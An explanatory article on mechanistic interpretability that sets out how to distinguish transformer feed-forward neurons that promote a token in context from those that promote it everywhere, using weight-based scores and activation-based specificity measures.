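# Telling apart feed-forward neurons that promote a token in context from those that promote it everywhere

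## How a feed-forward neuron raises a token's score

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part that carries information between positions in the text and a feed-forward part that works on one position at a time. The hidden units of the feed-forward part are its neurons. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 36,864 of them.

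An active feed-forward neuron raises the scores of some tokens and lowers the scores of others. Some neurons raise a given token's score mainly where that token comes next, while others raise it nearly everywhere. The two kinds can look the same on a single prompt where the token is correct, which is often where researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, first find a neuron. The literature has no settled name for the distinction. "Context-conditioned promoter" is a descriptive label for the first kind and "unconditional promoter" for the second, and their exact meaning depends on a short piece of algebra.

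### From text to logits

A model of this kind breaks the probability of a text into a chain of next-token predictions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, derive the chain from the ordinary rule for joint probabilities: the probability of the first token, times the probability of each later token given everything before it. For a text of three tokens $A$, $B$ and $C$ this comes to

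$$P(A,B,C)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B).$$

The model therefore makes about a thousand predictions for a text of a thousand tokens, one per position, and the same neuron takes part in all of them.

At each position the model maintains a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the current token's embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the input) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in, so it can cancel earlier material only by adding the negative of that material.

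A feed-forward layer takes the normalised stream $v$, compares it with the input weights $k_i$ of each neuron, passes each result through a non-linear function $g$, and uses the outcome to weight a second set of vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(v)=\sum_i a_i\,w_i,\qquad a_i=g(v\cdot k_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its output weight vector. $k_i$ and $w_i$ are fixed after training, but $a_i$ is recomputed at every position.

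*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offered an influential interpretation of this sum. It conjectured that a neuron's input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the preceding text, and that its output weights act as a value that represents the tokens likely to follow the pattern. Under this interpretation, the neuron promotes tokens in context, raising the scores of fitting tokens when its pattern occurs. The equation doesn't guarantee this, because a key can match a pattern so common that the neuron responds almost all the time.

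That paper also treated activations as non-negative, which is true for ReLU, a function that replaces negative inputs with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, which allows activations as low as about −0.17. Many newer models use gated layers, where the activation is a product of two terms and can be strongly negative or strongly positive. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) therefore describes a gated neuron's positive and negative activating examples separately.

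After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score per token, the logit $z_t$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

### The direct contribution of one neuron

Because every component adds to the residual stream, the final logit splits into one term per component. Let $h(x)$ be the residual stream at position $x$ after the last layer. It consists of the token embedding, the outputs of all attention heads (the separate units of the attention parts), and a term $a_i(x)\,w_i$ for every neuron in every layer. In a model with the now common RMS normalisation, the last step divides $h(x)$ by its root mean square $r(x)$ and multiplies it, entry by entry, by a learned gain vector $\gamma$.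 The logit of token $t$ is then

$$z_t(x)=\frac{(\gamma\odot h(x))\cdot u_t}{r(x)},$$

where $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Putting the sum in place of $h(x)$ and picking out the term for neuron $i$ gives its direct contribution:

$$c_{i,t}(x)=\frac{a_i(x)\,s_{i,t}}{r(x)},\qquad s_{i,t}=(\gamma\odot w_i)\cdot u_t.$$

Ferrando and colleagues use the same product of activation, output weights and unembedding vector but omit the normalisation. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, includes the normalisation for whole layers and treats $r(x)$ as a fixed number measured on the actual run. Older models such as GPT-2 also subtract the vector's mean before scaling it, which changes the value of $s_{i,t}$, but $s_{i,t}$ is still a constant.

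In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call the dot product, which is the same for every input, the token's "static score". They call the activation, which is the same for every token at a given position, the "dynamic coefficient". They leave the normalisation out of the main derivation and report that their findings hold when they include it.

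In the equation for $c_{i,t}(x)$, the score $s_{i,t}$ is constant and $r(x)$ is always positive. Apart from the scaling by $r(x)$, only the activation varies from one position to the next, so the two kinds of promoter differ only in when they are active and with what sign.

Whether a neuron raises or lowers a token's score depends on the sign of its activation as well as on its output weights. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven models close parentheses in Python code, where one token can stand for one, two, three or four closing parentheses. One neuron in CodeLlama-7b, a code model from Meta, has the single parenthesis among the ten lowest-scoring tokens of its output weights and the triple and quadruple ones among its fifty highest. Its activation averages −1.04 on prompts that need one parenthesis and 1.29 on prompts that need four. A negative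 activation times a negative static score is a positive contribution, so the same weights raise the single parenthesis in the first case and the longer tokens in the second. The activation can be this negative because CodeLlama has gated layers; a GELU neuron could not reach −1.04.

*ACE* (2025), a paper on editing the facts stored in a model, states as a theorem that each neuron's contribution to a logit is additive and independent of all the others. The proof leaves out the final normalisation. With normalisation, $r(x)$ depends on the whole stream, so a larger output from one neuron changes the scaling of every other contribution. The theorem also describes a finished run of the model. If a researcher removes a neuron and reruns the model, later layers receive a different input and their outputs change, so the neuron's total effect can differ from its direct contribution.

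### Promotion is relative to other tokens

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Logits therefore have no absolute scale, as Ferrando and colleagues point out. A neuron that adds 2 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary promotes no token, even if it does this at every position.

A positive contribution can even go with a falling probability. Suppose a neuron adds $\Delta_v$ to the logit of each token $v$. The new probability of token $t$ is

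$$p'_t=p_t\,\frac{e^{\Delta_t}}{\sum_v p_v\,e^{\Delta_v}},$$

which exceeds $p_t$ only if $e^{\Delta_t}$ is larger than the average of $e^{\Delta_v}$ over the vocabulary, weighted by the old probabilities. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a neuron that adds 1, 3 and 0 to their logits. The first token's logit has gone up by 1, yet its probability drops from 0.5 to about 0.18, because the second token gained more. Geva and colleagues write that a positive score increases a token's probability. Their derivation treats the denominator of the softmax as a constant, and the claim fails in cases like this one.

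A common remedy is the logit difference, which subtracts a component's contribution to a comparison token from its contribution to the token under study. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) use it to filter out components that raise several tokens indiscriminately. Because the logit difference compares tokens at one position, it doesn't show whether a component also raises the same token relative to the same comparison token at every other position.

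### Two kinds of promoter, and the range between them

A position in a text is a target position for a given token if that token actually comes next, and an off-target position otherwise. A context-conditioned promoter raises the token's logit, relative to other tokens, mainly at target positions, while an unconditional promoter raises it by a similar amount at both. A neuron's specificity is how much more it promotes the token at target positions than at off-target positions, and there are several ways to measure it.

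An unconditional promoter acts roughly like a bias term, a constant that some models add to each logit. This can help because some tokens are far more common than others, and always raising a common token's score improves predictions on average, even though it carries no information about the current text. A neuron that fires often isn't necessarily unconditional. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines seven neurons that fire on more than 75% of tokens, but a neuron can fire that often and still vary so much in strength that its effect on a particular token's score is concentrated in a few places.

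The two definitions are the ends of a range, with a large region between them. In a model that reads from left to right, a neuron's activation depends only on the text up to its own position. That text never includes the correct next token, so the neuron can at best respond to cues that make the token likely. If two documents begin "Last year she moved to New" and one continues with "York" and the other with "Zealand", every activation at "New" is identical in both. A neuron that promotes " York" at that position must therefore do so in both documents.

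The invented numbers in the following table illustrate how much three neurons might add to the logit of " York" relative to other tokens.

| Text so far | Actual next token | Responds to New York landmarks | Responds to "New" | Responds to everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Statue of Liberty stands in New | York | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Last year she moved to New | York | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Last year she moved to New | Zealand | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
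| The cat lay down on the | mat | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The landmark neuron is a context-conditioned promoter, though it misses one of the two target positions. The last neuron is an unconditional promoter. The neuron that responds to "New" falls in between, because it is sensitive to context but responds to one where " York" is plausible and often wrong. It looks highly specific if the off-target positions come from ordinary prose, where nearly all of them resemble the last row, but close to unconditional if they come from a travel guide to New Zealand. Off-target promotion alone is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is insensitive to context, since the neuron may just be responding to an imperfect cue.

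Parenthesis tokens are a real example of this middle region. When the CodeLlama neuron described above has a positive activation, it raises the scores of both the triple and the quadruple parenthesis, because both score highly in its output weights. Rai and colleagues call this "noisy promotion", meaning that a neuron has to promote the correct token and a wrong one at the same time. Their term concerns several tokens at one position, but it also matters across positions, because any position where four parentheses are due and the neuron raises both tokens is off-target for the triple parenthesis.

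### Why one prompt cannot separate them

In the first row of the table, all three neurons contribute exactly 2.0, so an analysis of that prompt alone would rank them equal, however precise the measurement. The definitions compare activations across many target and many off-target positions, but a single prompt gives only one activation per neuron, at one target position. Taking the logit difference between " York" and " Zealand" would not separate the neurons either if all three favour " York" by the same margin.

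Miller and colleagues found this situation in CodeLlama-7b, with attention heads in place of neurons. They wrote 168 prompts, each an unfinished line of Python that needed two, three or four closing parentheses as its next token. On the prompts that needed two, head 0 in layer 30 and head 24 in layer 27 made the largest positive contributions to the logit difference. Both attended mostly to the innermost function call still open, so their attention patterns also suggested that they did the same thing. On the prompts that needed three or four, the head in layer 30 still promoted the correct token, but the head in layer 27 still promoted the double parenthesis and so worked against the correct token.

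The result does not fully carry over to neurons, because an attention head can write a different vector at each position and a neuron can only rescale one. The point about evidence still applies, since agreement on prompts where the token is correct did not show what each head did elsewhere. The evidence that the layer 27 head is unconditional is also limited. It promotes the double parenthesis across all 168 prompts, but every prompt called for some number of closing parentheses, so the head might not do the same in the middle of an English sentence.

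### What depends on the difference

A context-conditioned promoter helps explain why a model chose a particular word in a particular context. An unconditional promoter helps explain why the word has a high score in general, and it would have contributed about the same amount if the model had chosen a different word.

Rana's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, show how misleading a large contribution can be. Rana asked questions with one natural answer and forbade the model to use it. On questions where that answer would otherwise have had a probability of at least 0.8, the feed-forward part of the last layer added an average of 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit when the model broke the rule and 9.7 when it obeyed. Failures differed from successes by this gap of 2.7, together with slightly weaker opposition from attention (−0.8 against −1.2). These figures are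 for whole layers in one model and for the forbidden word's logit alone, so some of the increase may be a shift that other tokens shared.

The distinction also matters for steering, which means altering a model's activations as it runs to change its output. Multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor $\alpha$ adds $(\alpha-1)\,c_{i,t}(x)$ to the token's logit at each position, before any response from later layers or the final normalisation. Most of this increase occurs where the token belongs if the neuron is a context-conditioned promoter, but it occurs everywhere if the neuron is an unconditional one. Rai and colleagues scaled components by factors between 1.1 and 2.0 at all positions, since nobody knows beforehand where a closing parenthesis will be due. Boosting neurons alone brought little or no improvement. In GPT-2 XL, boosting sixty neurons had no effect on prompts that needed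 three parentheses, while boosting five attention heads raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The researchers suggest that a neuron can serve at most two of the four cases and may need other components to have any influence, so the result does not establish poor specificity as the cause.

Someone steering a model sometimes wants a neuron that promotes a token in every context. Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half by increasing the weight of ten neurons' outputs. They wanted a general change of tone, so a neuron that acted only in rare contexts would have been less useful.

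Editing a model means changing its weights for good, for instance to correct a fact. If an editor adds a vector $d$ to the output weights of neuron $i$, the direct change in the logit of token $t$ is

$$\frac{a_i(x)\,(\gamma\odot d)\cdot u_t}{r(x)}$$

at every position where the neuron is active. An edit to a neuron that responds to one narrow cue should stay local, and the same edit to a neuron that is active throughout would leak into unrelated text. This is a prediction from the algebra. The additive formula in *ACE* is consistent with it but does not test it, and later layers could dampen or amplify the leak.

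## What a neuron's weights show

Static scores don't depend on the input, so a researcher can compute them for every neuron and every token without running the model. The input weights can also be read without running the model, and they give some information about what activates a neuron.

### Output weights as a list of tokens

Multiplying a neuron's output weight vector by the unembedding matrix gives one static score for each token in the vocabulary. A positive activation raises the highest-scoring tokens most and lowers the lowest-scoring tokens most. The method assumes that the neuron's output reaches the end of the model more or less unchanged, which is a safer assumption in late layers than in early ones.

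In 2022, Geva and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of such lists. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer of GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns shared by at least four of each neuron's thirty highest-scoring tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's list, for example, included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The students matched 55% of the top tokens for WikiLM and 37% for GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

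The lists therefore carry real information, but people also see patterns in noise, and almost two thirds of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low because the students judged rare words and word fragments without context. When the researchers added up the outputs of all the neurons in a GPT-2 layer and projected the sum, the share of tokens that fitted a concept fell to 12%, excluding function words and punctuation.

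In the same study, Geva and colleagues tested whether feed-forward layers work mainly by raising good candidates or by lowering bad ones. When a layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 pushed the leading candidate token out of first place, they examined the ten neurons with the largest outputs in that layer. On average, these neurons still gave the displaced token a slightly positive score of 0.1, compared with 1.3 for a token that had just moved into first place and stayed there. The displaced token typically lost first place because other tokens gained more, and they concluded that the layers work mainly by raising good candidates.

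### The congruence score

A token list describes one neuron. To search a whole model for neurons tied to particular tokens, researchers need a single number per neuron. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023), a write-up of a hackathon project on a neuron that promotes " an", introduced the term "congruence" for the dot product between a neuron's output weights and a token's embedding. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, turned it into a score by taking the largest value over the vocabulary $\mathcal V$:

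$$C_i=\max_{t\in\mathcal V}\; w_i\cdot e_t .$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, which in GPT-2 is also its unembedding vector. $C_i$ is therefore the neuron's highest static score, apart from the gain in the final normalisation. Neo and colleagues computed it for GPT-2 Large and found that the highest-scoring neuron for a token tends to be in a later layer. They took the forty highest-scoring neurons from each of the last five layers and called them "next-token neurons".

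A neuron can score high for more than one token. Miller and Neo looked for neurons that were much more congruent with a token than any other neuron was, and one they found for " though" was also highly congruent with " however". They then kept only pairs in which each was the other's most congruent match. They ranked these pairs by multiplying the margin over the token's second-best neuron by the margin over the neuron's second-best token. The top pair in GPT-2 Large was the token "i" and a neuron in layer 33. A handful of odd tokens also appear near the top of many unrelated neurons' lists. Miller and Neo tentatively attribute this to hubness, the tendency of a few vectors in a high-dimensional space to be close to many others.

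A reader of the post asked why it didn't use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors. The reply was that length matters, because if two neurons have the same output direction but one has output weights a hundred times larger, that neuron has a hundred times the effect on the logit. That is true if both have the same activation. But in a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's input weights and input bias and halving its output weights would halve its congruence without changing what the neuron does. The dot product is therefore the right quantity for the direct contribution only when the neuron's activation has also been measured.

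Miller and Neo say they don't know whether congruence captures the extent to which a neuron predicts a token. Attention heads or a group of less congruent neurons may do the predicting, the neuron may also raise rival tokens, and later layers may cancel its output.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

The highest score is one of about fifty thousand, and the distribution of the rest is also informative. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights. They found that 1–5% of neurons, depending on the model, were universal, meaning that they had a counterpart in the other copies that was active on the same text. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers had one of three patterns in their output weights.

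A prediction neuron raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and barely changes most others. One such neuron raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron instead lowers a coherent set, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron shifts most of the vocabulary, raising one part and lowering the other. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron that raises tokens beginning with a space and lowers those that don't.

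Three statistics pick out these patterns automatically. Variance measures how widely the scores spread. Skew is the average cubed difference from the mean, in units of the standard deviation, and its sign shows which side the extreme values are on. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same difference and is large when a few values are very far from the mean. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

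Suppose a prediction neuron adds the same amount to the scores of 100 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 and nothing to the rest. The amounts it adds across the vocabulary have a skew of about 22 and a kurtosis of about 498. A suppression neuron that subtracts the same amount from those tokens has the same kurtosis but a skew of about −22. A partition neuron that adds this amount to half the vocabulary and subtracts it from the other half has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 1, but its variance is about 500 times as large. High kurtosis therefore identifies prediction and suppression neurons, the sign of the skew distinguishes the two, and high variance identifies partition neurons.

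Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found this in all five copies and saw largely the same pattern in five Pythia models. They argue that late layers build predictions by suppressing tokens as well as promoting them, a correction to Geva and colleagues. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gurnee and colleagues classified neurons by their weights, while Geva and colleagues measured how the most active neurons affected the leading candidate.

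Gurnee and colleagues also found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years is most active just before a year. They guess that such neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines them with several year-promoting neurons to produce a well-calibrated estimate. Someone looking only at activity would mistake the year-suppressing neuron for a context-conditioned promoter of years, so its static scores are needed to show that it suppresses them.

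Some neurons affect predictions even though their static scores barely favour any token. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of one copy of GPT-2 medium has unusually large weights, yet its scores vary less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron in the model. When Gurnee and colleagues increased its activation, the final normalisation divided the residual stream by a larger number. This moved all the logits closer together and made the model less certain, but hardly changed the order of the tokens. They call it an entropy neuron. It reduces the model's confidence through $r(x)$, which the static scores leave out.

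### Why both ends of the list matter

When its activation is negative, a neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its token list and suppresses those at the top. This matters mainly in gated models, as with the CodeLlama neuron for parentheses.

Gated neurons have two input weight vectors, a gate vector $w_{\text{gate}}$ and a linear input vector $w_{\text{in}}$. In the common SwiGLU version the activation is

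$$a=\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot v)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot v),$$

where Swish is a smooth function that resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. When the gate is strongly positive, the sign of the activation is the sign of $w_{\text{in}}\cdot v$, which can go either way.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, the output weight vector, leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. The reversal swaps the two ends of the token list, so it is arbitrary which end is the top. A congruence score that takes only the maximum would therefore give a different token after the reversal, even though the neuron functions the same way. Multiplying $w_{\text{in}}$ by any positive factor and dividing $w_{\text{out}}$ by the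 same factor also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the size of the score isn't fixed either.

Skew has the same weakness. Gerstner and Schütze wanted to apply the categories of Gurnee and colleagues to OLMo-7B, an open model with gated layers, but could not tell prediction from suppression by skew alone. Instead, they guessed the usual sign of each neuron's activation from the angle between its two input vectors. When the vectors point in similar directions, an input that opens the gate also tends to make the second factor positive, so the activation tends to be positive rather than negative, as it would be if they pointed in opposite directions. This method gave 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, but Gerstner and Schütze describe the guess as not very trustworthy. The totals also depend on the cutoffs they chose, which left more than 99% of OLMo's neurons without any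 of Gurnee and colleagues' labels.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze's main proposal is to compare a neuron's input weights with its output weights. Both are vectors in the same space as the residual stream, so the cosine between them shows whether the neuron writes something similar to what it responds to. They sort gated neurons into six types and treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. For the gate, only the cosine's absolute value matters, because the sign changes under the reversal described above.

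| Type | Output and linear input | Output and gate | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | aligned | adds more of the direction that activates it |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | unrelated | strengthens one direction if another is present |
| Depletion | opposite | aligned | removes the direction that activates it |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | weakens one direction if another is present |
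| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned | adds or removes the gate direction, depending on the linear input |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | writes a direction that it doesn't read |

In this scheme, "conditional" means that a second direction has to be present in the residual stream. That direction might be present nearly everywhere, so a conditional neuron may not be one that promotes its token only in particular contexts.

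Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to twelve models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In all of them, enrichment is typical of the early to middle layers, and the last layers tend towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fall into one of the first five types, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In layers 7 to 11, the share in the first five types rises to half. Computing the cosines took less than a minute per model on one graphics card, while recording where OLMo's neurons were most active in 20 million tokens of text took about 25 hours.

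They then examined one neuron of each type in the last four layers of OLMo-7B, choosing neurons with clear token lists. They compared each neuron's weights with the texts that activated it most.

| Type | Token promoted | Condition, as read from the weights | Strongest activation in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | "review" | "review" is already likely | after the description of an e-book, before "Reviews" |
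| Conditional enrichment | "well" | both input vectors indicate "well" | on "Oh", before ", well" |
| Depletion | "again" | the stream points away from "again" | before "Meanwhile", where the neuron lowers "again" |
| Conditional depletion | "these" | "today" or "nowadays" is likely and "these" is not | after "at the drop of a hat", before a full stop |
| Proportional change | "when" | words about time are likely and "when" is not | on "at", before "as soon as" |
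| Orthogonal output | "there" | a word like "here" or "therein" is likely | after "here or", before "there" |

All six neurons can promote a specific word, and they would fall into one category if classified by their output weights alone. Their input weights distinguish them. The "review" neuron amplifies a prediction that earlier layers have already made, so it can be no more specific than those layers. The "these" neuron introduces a word that the model wasn't yet predicting, presumably because "these days" is another way of saying "nowadays". The "when" neuron promotes its word with a negative activation, so a reader who looked only at the top of its list would miss it.

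The examples also show that a neuron's strongest activation need not fall on a target position. The promoted word or a form of it came next only for the "review" and "there" neurons. A comma came before "well", and "these" and "when" didn't follow, although Gerstner and Schütze consider "these days" a plausible continuation in the "these" example. One text per neuron is too little to estimate specificity. They also acknowledge that choosing neurons they expected to be interpretable is a kind of cherry-picking.

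Several of the six also have what Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Their two input vectors are at a wide angle to each other, yet both are similar to the same token's vector. For example, in two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.7 with (1, 1). If both input vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would activate positively for every input in the right half of the plane. With (1, 0) as the gate and (0, 1) as the linear input, strong positive activations occur only in the upper right quarter. The second arrangement is a narrower test for the same concept, which may explain why so many gated neurons have input vectors nearly at right angles.

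### Splitting one neuron into several channels

Token lists are hardest to read when a neuron serves several unrelated purposes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a single weight vector into parts, each with a clearer list. ROTATE is based on the observation that neurons known to encode one concept have high kurtosis, typically higher than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

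Given a weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a nearby vector $v$ with a more extreme distribution of scores. It minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\lambda\,\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(Uv)\bigr)+1-\cos(w,v),$$

where $U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term rewards high kurtosis and the rest keeps $v$ close to the original neuron. The result is one "vocabulary channel". ROTATE then masks the tokens that stand out in this channel and searches again, up to fifty times per vector. It also masks a set of badly trained tokens with extreme embeddings, which would otherwise attract the search every time.

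The researchers tried this on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To test the input side, they split the gate vector into channels, found the texts on which each neuron was most active, and assigned each text to the channel that matched it best. Removing that channel from the gate vector moved the neuron's activation on those texts towards zero, while removing another channel changed it little. Different input channels thus account for different triggers of the same neuron.

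To test the output side, the researchers removed one channel from a neuron's output weights. They inserted the vector, before and after the removal, into a prompt whose examples simply repeat a word, so that the model would put the vector's content into words. Tokens from the removed channel became 87% to 90% less frequent. When the researchers removed a different channel, the same tokens became 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points. The channels are clearly distinct, but the large standard deviations show that removing one channel changed another considerably in many cases. The test also covers only the content of an isolated vector, and the neuron's effect on the next token in ordinary text could differ.

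A neuron's input channels respond to different texts, but a single activation multiplies its whole output vector, so every output channel contributes whenever the neuron is active. For example, a neuron that responds to both recipes and chess and promotes both " oven" and " bishop" would promote " bishop" in the middle of a recipe. This mixing of concepts, called polysemanticity, can therefore produce off-target promotion even if each trigger is narrow.

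ROTATE uses no text, but the evidence for it relies on text. To describe a channel in words, the researchers gave a language model its top tokens and the texts that matched it best. A judge model then had to pick which of five descriptions fit a highly activating text. It was right 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the channels explain a substantial part, but far from all, of what activates these neurons.

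### What the weights leave open

Two neurons can have nearly the same output weights but activate in different contexts. *Darkness Visible* describes one neuron whose output direction has a cosine similarity of 0.838 with the average direction of the seven very active neurons mentioned earlier. It promotes the same tokens as they do but in different contexts, and this difference would not show in their token lists.

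Input weights narrow the possibilities without settling them. A simple GPT-2 neuron has a positive activation when $k_i\cdot v+b_i>0$, where $b_i$ is a learned bias. The weights fix this boundary exactly, but the share of positions beyond it depends on which vectors $v$ real text produces. The same is true of specificity. If $t'$ is a comparison token, the difference between a neuron's average direct effect at target and off-target positions is

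$$(s_{i,t}-s_{i,t'})\left(\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{a_i}{r}\,\middle|\,\text{target}\right]-\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{a_i}{r}\,\middle|\,\text{off-target}\right]\right).$$

The first bracket depends only on the weights, but the second requires activations measured on text. For a neuron that promotes the token everywhere, the second bracket is close to zero, no matter how large the first is.

Predicting a neuron's activations from its weights can also give wrong answers. The two input vectors of the "again" neuron point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.72, which should make its activation mostly negative. Gerstner and Schütze were surprised to find that it was often positive, with values ranging from −3.48 to 5.12.

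Weights can reveal much more when combined with a small amount of text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small whose attention is spread widely and depends little on content. Such a head calculates the weight of each earlier token by dividing by a total that stays fairly stable across texts of the same kind. Gibson measured these totals on one calibration text and used them to approximate the heads' combined output as a linear summary of the surrounding words. This summary and the neurons' input weights were enough to identify hundreds of context-sensitive neurons in that layer. The approach depends on heads of this kind, and it shows what a neuron responds to but not how often that occurs.

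A neuron's weights have some statistical connection with how often it is active. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have a strongly negative input bias and to be active less often than others. They also found an unexpectedly close relation between how often a neuron's activation is positive and the cosine between its input and output weights. In almost all neurons that were active very often, these weights pointed in nearly opposite directions. The researchers could establish this only by measuring activations over 100 million tokens, and they list it among the results they don't fully understand. Most of these very active neurons are in the first quarter of the network, so the relation offers little help with the late neurons whose token lists are easiest to read.

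## What a neuron's activity across positions shows

A neuron's weights show which tokens it can promote, but not where it promotes them. To find that out, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the neuron's activation at every position and computes its direct contribution to a given token's logit. The researcher labels a position target if that token comes next in the text and off-target if it doesn't. The neuron's specificity depends on how well its contributions separate target positions from off-target ones.

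Activations alone are not enough because they omit the sign of the static score, which distinguishes the year-suppressing neuron of Gurnee and colleagues from a neuron that promotes years. The neuron's contribution should also be relative to other tokens, so $c(x)$ is its contribution to the token under study at position $x$ minus its contribution to a comparison token.

### Ways to measure specificity

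Let $\mu_T$ be the mean of $c(x)$ over target positions and $\mu_O$ its mean over off-target positions. The two simplest measures are the difference and the ratio:

$$D=\mu_T-\mu_O,\qquad R=\frac{\mu_T}{\mu_O}.$$

Research on image classifiers often uses a normalised difference instead:

$$S=\frac{\mu_T-\mu_O}{\mu_T+\mu_O}.$$

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted this index from neuroscience to measure how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of images than to the rest, and called the property "class selectivity". If activations are never negative, $S$ is 0 when the unit's average activation is the same for all classes and 1 when the unit is active for only one class.

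A second group of measures counts the positions where the contribution exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{precision}=P(\text{target}\mid c>\theta),\qquad \text{recall}=P(c>\theta\mid\text{target}).$$

Precision is the share of positions above the threshold that are targets, and recall is the share of targets above the threshold. The false-alarm rate, $P(c>\theta\mid\text{off-target})$, is the share of off-target positions above the threshold. Lift is precision divided by the token's base rate, the share of all positions where the token comes next. A lift of 1 means the neuron's contribution gives no information about whether the token follows.

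The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, avoids the choice of a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from the highest contribution to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen target position has a higher contribution than a randomly chosen off-target position, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(c_T>c_O)+\tfrac12 P(c_T=c_O).$$

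An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. With an AUC of 1, every target position has a higher contribution than every off-target position.

### Two invented neurons

In an example text with 1,000 positions, a certain token comes next at 20 of them. At those 20 positions, neurons A and B each contribute an average of 2.0 logits to the token. At the other 980, A contributes an average of 0.1 and B an average of 1.9. These numbers and the rest of the table are invented. The threshold is 1 logit.

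| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Ratio of means | 20 | 1.05 |
| Normalised difference | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Targets above the threshold | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Off-target positions above the threshold | 30 of 980 | 960 of 980 |
| Recall | 90% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.1% | 98.0% |
| Precision | 37.5% | 2.0% |
| Lift | 18.8 | 1.02 |

A is a context-conditioned promoter and B is close to an unconditional one. B has higher recall because a neuron that promotes a token everywhere also promotes it at every target position, but its precision is almost exactly the base rate of 2%. A's precision is almost nineteen times the base rate but still under one half, so most of the positions where it strongly promotes the token are off-target.

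Precision depends heavily on how the researcher samples the text. If $\pi$ is the base rate in the sample, $\rho$ the recall and $\varphi$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\rho}{\pi\rho+(1-\pi)\varphi}.$$

Suppose the researcher keeps the 20 targets and draws 20 off-target positions at random, which raises $\pi$ to one half. The expected precision is now about 97% for A and about 50% for B, although neither neuron has changed. A reader who saw only the 97% would conclude that A almost never promotes the token in the wrong place, but in ordinary text most of the places where A promotes it are wrong.

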